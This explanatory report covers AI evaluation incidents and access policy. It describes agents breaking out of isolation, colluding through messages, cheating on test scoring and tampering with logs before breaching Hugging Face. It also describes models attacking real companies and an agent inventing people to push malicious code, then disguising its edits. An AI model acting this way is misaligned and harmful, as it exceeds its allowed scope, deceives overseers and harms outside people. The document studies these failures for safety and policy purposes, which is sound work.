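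These models may not have been helpful-only. Anthropic says the models in its own tests had kept their safety training, so they were not. UK AISI mentions disabling only the classifiers, and OpenAI doesn't mention a helpful-only version in either of its accounts. A helpful-only agent might well behave worse, since its training makes it less likely to decline a harmful step.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

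OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks. It had tried to cut the agents off from the internet and to keep agents with different tasks separate. The agents got around both restrictions by exploiting software flaws, some previously unknown. They left one another messages, divided up the work and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to find solutions to their tasks. An unreleased research model, comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, did most of the damage. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI came forward five days later.

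There is good evidence that the model's own conduct was a cause of the incident. One agent wrote in its reasoning that it should not do unauthorised harm to real infrastructure, and paused, but went ahead after another agent posted "GO". Other agents saw what was happening and declined to join in, so the situation did not force agents to take part.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) presents similar evidence from outside investigators, who worked on OpenAI's premises for a total of six days. In a summary of the findings, Greenblatt (2026) reports that the agents found a way to cheat on ExploitGym within four hours. They then spent days trying to make the scoring system accept their cheats, and tried to tamper with logs. This behavior is hard to explain as confusion about which computers belonged to the exercise.

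The behaviour probably stemmed partly from training. OpenAI found that during a training run that contributed to the research model, agents increasingly probed their surroundings for ways to cheat, and that training then reinforced this. The tasks also gave agents no good way to stop. The 898 tasks included 198 (22%) that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the agents' message board. Part of that imbalance is expected, because agents have little reason to ask for help with easy tasks. It still suggests that testers should check whether a task has a solution before leaving a persistent agent to work on it.

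The lack of safeguards also contributed to the incident. In later tests, OpenAI found that the model's tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software. The company also estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be too optimistic, because OpenAI used what it learned from the investigation to improve its monitors' detection of this kind of behaviour.

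The isolation was real but inadequate, and OpenAI missed chances to fix it. In late May, one of its teams had seen an agent using the message board and had also seen cases of forbidden internet access. The leaders who handled a related outage in early July did not know how significant these observations were. They rebuilt the affected system and restarted the tests, and by 8 July agents had found new ways out.

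All three causes therefore have good support, but it is still unclear why the model behaved as it did. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to be able to run the models themselves, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. METR also suggests retraining models without parts of the data to see whether the behaviour changes. This work could not all be done in six days at OpenAI's offices.

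### Connections left open by mistake

In Anthropic's tests with Irregular, a misunderstanding between the two companies left the internet connection open, so the agents did not have to break out of isolation. Anthropic had told its models that they were in a simulation without internet access. The agents mostly used basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords. Closing the connection would have prevented all three incidents, so poor isolation is the best-supported cause.

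In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with a fictional target, and got into a database containing several hundred rows of the company's data. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems, including one belonging to a security company. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and compromised one company's application. Neither of the two organisations Anthropic had reached by 30 July had noticed anything.

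The models had been told that nothing was real, which is a considerable excuse for attacking what looked like a simulated target. That excuse is weaker once evidence suggests the target is real, and the three models responded to such evidence differently. In all four of its runs, Opus 4.7 eventually recognised in its written reasoning that the system was real, but carried on. Mythos 5 wrote early on that publishing the package would be unacceptable on the real internet, then convinced itself that it was still in a simulation. The research model stopped when it concluded that its target was real, but it had already broken in.

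Anthropic considers these incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' training, though it concedes that Mythos 5 fell short of ideal behaviour. The company benefits from that interpretation, but the evidence mostly supports it. Anthropic also notes that the most recent model behaved best. This is weak evidence of progress, because the incidents were not designed as a comparison and each model faced a different scenario.

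Missing safeguards also contributed. Anthropic says the protections on its public models would have blocked the behaviour, and real-time monitoring would have helped reveal the open connection sooner. The six runs were only about one in 23,500 of the 141,006 it reviewed, but a developer that runs tests on this scale should not ignore rare failures.

OpenAI's own test with Irregular went wrong in nearly the same way, again mostly because of poor isolation. A fictional target's name matched a real domain, and a model that had been told it was offline exploited the real website and used credentials it found to operate the site. OpenAI attributes the access to a misconfiguration and says the model mistook the site for part of the exercise.

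Irregular has reported related incidents with other developers' models in the same environment. The SC Media commentary *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* says that Irregular traced its customers' disclosures to one issue in a single test scenario. This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's account, in which each of the three incidents involved a different scenario. Either way, when several developers rely on one testing company, one mistake by that company can expose real systems to several developers' models.

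### The UK institute's 122 runs

UK AISI left the internet connection open so that agents could download tools as a human attacker would. It ran seven models a total of 122 times on two cyber ranges. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. The most serious was an attempt to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. The agent invented several people and used them to press the project's maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the agent, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless.

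The maintainer refused the code, and UK AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm. The institute contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it, but the activity had begun three days earlier. Nobody had built a monitor to watch the evaluation as it ran, so general security monitoring caught the activity instead.

The agents had open internet access and little to stop them, so *r* was 1 and *m* was close to 1. The share of runs with unsanctioned actions, about 8%, is therefore a rough estimate of *t* for this exercise. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs (21%) and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35 (3%), while the other five models took none in 44 runs combined.

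These percentages are less precise than they look because the runs affected one another. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate and explaining how to reuse its accounts, and later agents found them. The only GPT-5.6 Sol run used a credential that another laboratory's agent had left in public. Some of the ten runs might have gone as planned if the first agent had behaved as intended.

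The software developer Simon Willison found it "entirely unsurprising" that agents with open internet access and no cyber classifiers attacked real targets. The set-up did make attacks possible, and UK AISI acknowledges that it was too slow to reconsider the internet access as models improved. In some runs, an error in the instructions also led the agent to conclude that the task had no solution within the rules.

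The set-up only partly explains the agents' behaviour. According to OpenAI, the instructions identified the networks that agents were allowed to attack and several systems that were off limits, but did not specify how agents could use the internet. Some agents went out of bounds even when they had everything they needed to solve the task as intended, and nobody had told them to deceive anyone. The evidence that the model's conduct was a cause is therefore stronger here than in the Irregular tests, although UK AISI can't yet say when the agents recognised that they were dealing with real people. Among the missing safeguards, a cyber classifier might have blocked the malicious code, but messages from invented reviewers contain little that it would be designed to detect.

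### GPT-6 Astra in a simulation

UK AISI then studied the same kind of conduct without putting anyone at risk. Before GPT-6 Astra's release, it tested the model in a simulation of the internet and the people on it, again with the cyber classifiers off. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* reports that the institute first gave the model a summary of earlier failed attempts at its task. It then looked for supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker corrupts software that the real target will install.

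UK AISI published the results on 28 September. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), GPT-5.5 never completed an unsanctioned supply chain attack, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its runs and Astra in 29.2%. Astra still did so occasionally after the institute rewrote the instructions to say that only listed, local systems were in scope. Astra often asked for permission first, which the older models never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and Astra sometimes treated this as approval, even after noting that the reply was probably automated.

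A simulation like this can separate the models' conduct from the other two causes, opportunity and missing safeguards. Those are the same for every model, so any differences in the results come from the models. Testers can also change one instruction and repeat the test, which would be reckless on the real internet.

The results are less informative about what Astra would do elsewhere. UK AISI considers the main limitation to be that a model may act differently when it notices signs that its surroundings are artificial (simulation awareness). It might attack more freely because it treats everyone as fictional, as Anthropic's models did, or behave better because it has detected a test. The gap between Astra and Sol also reflects skill as well as willingness to attack. Astra is a much better hacker, so more of its attempts would succeed even if it made no more attempts than Sol.

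OpenAI's system card for Astra, by contrast, reports that the model stays within its authorised scope better than Sol and was flagged about half as often for more serious misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Both findings could be true, because a model may behave better in ordinary work but worse on difficult tasks that create an incentive to cheat. Cyber evaluations are more like those difficult tasks than like ordinary work.

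Under the formula, a high *t* is a problem even for careful testers. Suppose *t* is 0.292, isolation fails in one run in 1,000, and monitoring misses one attack in ten. The chance of an incident is then about 0.003% per run, but a developer that ran 141,006 tests could expect about four incidents. The isolation and monitoring figures are invented, and few tests tempt a model as strongly as UK AISI's did. The calculation also treats *r* as fixed, whereas OpenAI's agents raised it by looking for flaws. As models become more capable, the same isolation will fail more often.

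### Pauses and new controls

Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day its review found signs of internet access. It has since resumed testing, according to ITPro. Irregular paused the affected evaluations and added safeguards to the environment. It is also writing guidance on containment. Anthropic has promised to check testing companies more thoroughly and monitor transcripts more widely.

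OpenAI isolated the research model's weights, paused some training and delayed its largest planned run. It now requires chain-of-thought monitoring for every evaluation in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI is also training models to stop or ask for clarification when a task is broken or impossible. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Pauses Some Development of Astra Model on Security Concerns* reports that on 7 August OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet its stricter security requirements.

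OpenAI promised to review how it handles requests for internet access or lowered safeguards in outside tests, and how it agrees on the scope of those tests and the conditions for stopping them. The SC Media commentary recommends that testing companies also record the configuration of every run. If a tester discovers a fault months later, those records could let its customers find out whether the fault affected them.

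UK AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. In *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (1 October 2026), it announced that most evaluation work could resume after the first phase of changes. The institute has introduced monitoring during tests, reassessed how it designs evaluations, and tightened its controls on internet access, which testers must now justify each time instead of granting by default.

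A later test suggests that the changes help but don't prevent every mistake. UK AISI ran GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on its hardest cyber range, Zero Energy, without internet access. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that a misconfiguration gave both models more access inside the range than intended. The error made the test easier but exposed no outsiders. GPT-6 Astra completed the range in all 11 uninterrupted runs and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12, while GPT-5.6 Sol never completed it.

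### Whether the tests should stop

The case for stopping such tests is that they put people at risk without their consent. A volunteer who maintains free software, for example, never agreed to be the last defence against a government's test. UK AISI itself says that the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases and depended on human vigilance. Testers also can't promise that another mistake would be as harmless as the last one.

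The usual defense of these tests, that they revealed the problem, is convincing for UK AISI's incident, which showed sustained deception of real people that the institute had not seen before and led directly to the Astra simulation. It is less convincing for the Irregular tests, which mainly revealed a misconfigured environment, months after the earliest incidents.

A better argument against a complete stop is that the dangerous conduct began before the tests. OpenAI's agents were leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet during training in May, weeks before they attacked Hugging Face. A developer that stopped evaluating its agents would still be training them, but would know less about what they might do. Some potential attackers also already have models without safeguards. Nick Mo, who runs a security company, told Infosecurity Magazine that open-weight models with their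 safeguards removed have similar capabilities, though he offered no measurements.

The incidents make a strong case against combining disabled safeguards with open internet access by default. Zero Energy shows that testers can measure hacking ability with the internet off, and the Astra simulation shows that they can study misconduct without real victims. Such tests are somewhat less realistic. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warns that success on a range does not prove that a model can reliably compromise any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. But this limitation is usually easier to accept than the risk to outsiders.

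If a test needs the internet, testers could limit the agent to an approved list of sites and use a monitor that can block its actions as they happen. They should also tell the agent what is out of bounds, although the Astra results show that they can't rely on it to comply. Someone has to check that the restrictions work before the first run, because in the Irregular tests both companies thought the internet connection was already closed.

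## Who gets access and on what terms

Developers decide who may test their models without safeguards, and they mostly set the terms. They give access to government institutes, specialist evaluation organisations, and individual experts hired for a particular test. Independent researchers, who study AI safety without a contract, usually have to work with the public product or an open-weight model.

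| Group | Typical access | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government institutes | Helpful-only models or models with chosen safeguards off, sometimes for months | Can use classified knowledge and don't need the developer's money | Their own government can stop them from publishing |
| Specialist evaluators, such as SecureBio | Helpful-only models, often only for days | Bring their own tests and can compare several developers' models | Often depend on the developer for access, income and permission to publish |
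| Individual experts | A helpful-only model for a few hours | Know the dangerous subject well | The developer normally writes up the results |
| Independent researchers | The public product or an open-weight model | Choose their own questions | Refusals can hide a model's abilities, and the developer can close their accounts |

By default, OpenAI gives outside assessors only models it intends to release. It offers helpful-only models or non-public information when an evaluation requires them. The Frontier Model Forum similarly recommends giving assessors the minimum information necessary. It also notes that few organisations can do this work rigorously and securely, and that few people know both AI evaluation and a dangerous field.

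These are good reasons to be selective, particularly with a model that will answer any question. But the developer decides how much access is necessary. Evaluators who think they need more can rarely prove it, because they would need that access to show what they had missed.

### Depth of access and absence of safeguards

Charnock and colleagues distinguish three depths of access. With black-box access, evaluators send prompts and read the answers, sometimes along with the chain of thought. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's workings, such as the probability it gives to each possible next word, and lets evaluators fine-tune the model on their own data. With white-box access, evaluators can read and change the model's internal calculations. Charnock and colleagues then define three access levels, each combining a depth of access with the information and time evaluators get.

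| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, including snapshots, helpful-only versions, the chain of thought and the option to switch off classifiers | Basic facts, such as the model's standing instructions and a list of its safeguards | At least 20 business days | Minor updates and low-risk models |
| AL2 | Adds fine-tuning, next-word probabilities and the classifiers' responses | Adds detailed descriptions of the developer's own tests | At least 20 business days | Models that are significantly more capable than earlier ones |
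| AL3 | Adds the model's internal calculations and full access to the classifiers | Adds full internal reports and a breakdown of the training data | More than 20 business days | Major advances, or releases that depend on the results |

The levels describe how far evaluators can see into a model and how much they can change it, which is why a helpful-only model, probably the most dangerous version a developer has, appears at the lowest level. A biologist who types questions to a helpful-only model in a chat window has only black-box access, even though the model has no safeguards. A researcher who studies the internal calculations of the finished product has white-box access, but that model still refuses harmful requests.

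The biologist could obtain dangerous instructions, whereas the researcher could learn trade secrets about the model's design. These risks can overlap, because an evaluator who can fine-tune a guarded model can also train away its refusals. Still, a developer that announces "deep access" should also say which safeguards were on.

Charnock and colleagues think leading developers could offer AL2 today, because it is unlikely to pose significant security risks and existing technical and legal safeguards can probably reduce any that remain. They know of no outside evaluator that has had white-box access to a closed model. They judged companies' access levels from public information, so some companies may already give more access than they report.

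### What the EU Code requires

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) has some of the most detailed public rules on outside evaluators. The Code gives developers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) one way to meet their obligations under the EU's AI Act. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused. In a statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting say they assumed that only about 5 to 15 developers would have to meet the Act's obligations for the most advanced models.

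Before a developer that has signed the Code puts such a model on the market, qualified outsiders must test it for large-scale risks, including weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The developer may skip outside testing if the new model is about as safe as, or safer than, one that has already met the requirements. It may also skip it if it searched early for qualified evaluators, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, but failed to appoint any. It must then account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risks are acceptable.

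For tests before release, evaluators should have "adequate" access, including "as appropriate" to the version with the fewest safeguards. The commitment is firmer after release, when developers must give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and to its chain of thought. They must also provide the corresponding version with "the fewest safety mitigations implemented with regard to the systemic risk". The Code's example is "the helpful-only model version, if it exists".

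Because of the last three words, a developer that has never made a helpful-only model does not have to make one. Its evaluators might get the ordinary model with the classifiers off and still run into refusals. One argument for this exception is security, since a model that nobody has built cannot leak. But the Code also requires evaluations to bring out at least as much ability as the relevant attackers could, which is hard to do in biology without some way past the refusals.

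The Code doesn't specify which kinds of access are adequate for which models. Charnock and colleagues match their three access levels to the three standards that count as appropriate under the Code: best practice, the state of the art, and more innovative methods. They also infer that evaluators should get helpful-only models before release, because the costs and security risks are about the same before release as after. This inference is sensible, but they acknowledge that the Code can be read in other ways.

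Under the Code, a developer needs the evaluators' express permission to store or analyse the prompts and answers from outside tests before release. After release, it may do so only to assess and reduce large-scale risks. These rules protect evaluators' methods but, like zero data retention, make misuse harder to notice. Developers must also report to the EU's AI Office what access and resources evaluators received, so the regulator can at least check whether they were adequate.

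### How long evaluators get

The Code gives 20 business days, or four weeks, as an example of a suitable testing period for most risks and methods. Charnock and colleagues found that in 2025, some outside evaluators had only a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. UK AISI and Apollo Research, a non-profit that tests whether models deceive people, had less than a week with Sonnet 4.5. Both cases fall short of even the lowest access level. Longer testing is possible, as UK AISI spent months testing OpenAI's biological safeguards that same year.

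Shortening the access window can reduce testing disproportionately, because setup takes the same time however long the window is. Suppose that evaluators need two days for setup and three for each round of tests. They can finish six rounds in 20 business days, but only one round in five days. With a quarter of the time, they do a sixth of the testing, and they have no time to correct a faulty test or repeat a surprising result.

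Short testing windows suit developers because they take up less staff time and don't delay a release. A better argument for them is that a model may change a lot in its last four weeks of development, so evaluators who start early may not be testing the final version. A developer could largely solve this by letting evaluators build their tests on an earlier snapshot and keeping the last few days for the release version.

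The public figures for 2026 don't show whether evaluators now get 20 business days to test a new model before its release, because they come from other kinds of work. Outside investigators spent six days at OpenAI after its agents attacked Hugging Face. According to the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI gave six people from Apollo Research four months for a broader assessment in November.

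### The US government's access

CAISI, the US centre that found the vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, gained access to more companies' models in 2026 but then stopped reporting its findings. In May it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, adding to those it already had with OpenAI and Anthropic, for a total of five major laboratories according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*.

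Edwards (2026), in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*, reports that the new agreements cover tests before and after release, including in classified settings, and let specialists from other government agencies take part. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, and developers often gave it models with reduced or removed safeguards. As in the nuclear agency's tests of Claude, officials can test models on questions about weapons while keeping their own knowledge secret.

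On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order on testing AI models. The following week, *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal story in Hindustan Times, reported that administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while the government implemented the order. The White House had also told CAISI to take down its announcement of the May agreements.

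The story relies on unnamed sources, some of whom saw the instruction as part of a struggle over who tests models. Cairncross and his allies wanted security to count for more, which is understandable after the release of models that can carry out cyberattacks. But OpenAI urged officials to preserve the power of CAISI, which continued to evaluate models for the government.

By early August, the White House had completed a framework for testing advanced models' hacking abilities before release. Stanciuc (2026) stresses in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* that companies can choose whether to take part. The government can therefore ask a developer for an unguarded model, but the framework doesn't oblige the developer to provide one.

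The public reports did not resume once the framework was complete. In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story, reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research and had no permanent director. One director had lost the job within days in April, and his replacement resigned after a few months. The centre is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

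Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently become involved in supervising the centre, whose staff now report informally to a White House office. Critics worry that officials could alter or tone down findings that the industry dislikes. Others think that a centre closer to the president could gain influence and money. Even then, a centre that published nothing would help the government more than the public, who could not tell whether its tests had found a problem.

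The centre's technical work continues. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, a set of 600 questions about chemistry knowledge with both harmless and harmful uses, which Scale AI developed with the centre and announced in October. Scale AI tested about 30 models, which were generally right about half the time. They answered most of the questions, even ones they had recognised as potentially dangerous. DualChem gives the government another way to measure models, but it is a poor substitute for published findings about specific models the centre has tested without safeguards.

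### What became of the September pledges

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to bring in "embedded" evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with access like an employee's. Sam Altman of OpenAI made the same promise. Later that month, six companies signed the White House accord, agreeing to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) points out that evaluators have no uniform rules to rely on and much less power than the companies they assess.

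Anthropic has kept its promise fairly well so far. It gave six METR researchers company laptops, office space and internal tools much like those of its own risk teams, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which cites an October TechCrunch report. Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with them. It compares the arrangement to regulators placing permanent inspectors inside the largest banks.

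Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs thinks the comparison counts against Anthropic, because large banks get whole teams of examiners. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, he argues that six people cannot audit a leading AI laboratory and would spend most of their time keeping up with its documents. He is surely right about a complete audit, but six people can still investigate a few important questions well if they choose the questions and report what they left out.

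OpenAI's progress has been slower and less smooth. In October it dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Balesni says that former colleagues are now afraid to speak. That would seriously hinder embedded evaluators, who need employees to tell them which documents are worth reading.

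On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will examine whether OpenAI's training has encouraged models to work covertly against their developers, and whether the company would notice if they did. Evaluators receive some of the resources that OpenAI's researchers use, depending on what each assessment needs. thezvi praises the choice of evaluators but argues that they don't have the employee-level access Altman promised. That criticism seems fair, since an employee can come across problems outside an assigned task.

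These embedded evaluators mostly study how models behave and how companies supervise them, so their work doesn't replace tests in which a virologist assesses how much a helpful-only model could help someone make a weapon.

### Who pays and who approves publication

OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, in money or free use of its models, and some decline. It says payment never depends on the result. This rule stops a company from buying a particular result, but an evaluator that hopes for another contract still has a reason not to offend the client. Evaluators can avoid that problem by refusing payment, but only if they have other income. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that evaluators need a viable business model, and the Frontier Model Forum also sees a need for sustainable funding.

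An evaluator's other business with a laboratory creates a larger conflict of interest. Anthropic named the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for the work directly. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Accenture and Anthropic have also run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the laboratories they assess. Accenture does not appear to meet that standard. Anthropic acknowledges that the rules on funding are unsettled, and it is discussing pilots with non-profits that would use their own money.

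The right to publish matters at least as much as the source of the money, and the terms vary widely.

| Arrangement | Who decides on publication | Main restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's published contract excerpts | OpenAI, in writing | No confidential information, which includes the outputs of unreleased models |
| Apollo's assessment at OpenAI | Apollo | OpenAI may ask for the removal of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
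| Anthropic's lowest tier, which includes SecureBio | Anthropic | Evaluators need its permission to publish |
| Anthropic's middle tier | The evaluator | Evaluators get less information than METR |
| Anthropic's highest tier, currently only METR | METR | Anthropic may ask for removals in narrow categories, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of the model's architecture |
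| EU Code, for evaluators after release | The evaluator | The developer can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days |

OpenAI says it reviews publications to protect confidential information and check facts. It has approved detailed reports by METR, Apollo and Irregular, so the review does not block all publication. But outsiders can see only the reports that passed. The excerpted agreement also makes its own terms confidential, which could prevent an evaluator from explaining why a report never appeared.

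The restrictions are strictest for unguarded models. Under one excerpt, researchers can publish non-commercial findings about the public version of a model without OpenAI's approval, but they need approval for findings about an unreleased version, such as a helpful-only one. The company therefore has the most control over the results that are most informative about a model's dangerous abilities. Similarly, at Anthropic, a specialist in biological risks such as SecureBio has less freedom to publish than METR.

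Some of this control is necessary, because a report on a biology test could contain instructions that should not be published. The terms for METR and Apollo allow for this without giving the company a veto. Both organisations may say publicly that the company had material removed, and Apollo may explain how the removal affects its conclusions. If a developer applied the same rule to SecureBio, it could remove the name of a dangerous procedure but not the finding that the model had explained one correctly.

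Evaluators cannot always publish what they learn. Apollo can publish information from conversations with OpenAI's staff only if the company formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and describe how that limits its conclusions. This rule protects OpenAI from rumours and honest misunderstandings, but if a single employee makes an important claim, the public may learn only that OpenAI would not confirm something.

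### Legal protection for independent researchers

Researchers without a contract can publish without asking anyone, but their questions can look exactly like misuse, and a developer may close their accounts or threaten legal action for breaking its terms of use. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposed that developers promise not to sue researchers or suspend their accounts for good-faith safety research, provided they disclose flaws responsibly.

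The EU Code contains a limited version of this protection. Signatories may not retaliate, legally or technically, against outside evaluators for testing their models or publishing the findings. In return, evaluators must not intentionally disrupt the service, misuse confidential user data, endanger public safety or use their findings to make threats. They must also follow the developer's disclosure procedure. The developer may delay publication by more than 30 business days only in exceptional cases, such as when publishing the findings would materially increase the risk.

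This protection applies to evaluators whom the developer has accepted under its published criteria, so a graduate student who finds a jailbreak at home would probably not qualify. The wider proposal would cover that student, but it would also give malicious users an excuse when a developer catches them. Developers could reduce this problem by asking researchers to register their plans in advance, perhaps with a university or another body that the developer doesn't control.

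A safe harbour, a promise not to punish honest research, would make it easier to look for flaws in the safeguards of public products. It would not give anyone an unguarded model, so researchers who want to measure the abilities that refusals hide would still need an open-weight model or a place in a developer's programme. This division seems reasonable, because a safe harbour can cover thousands of people at little risk, whereas each additional person with a helpful-only model adds to the security risk.
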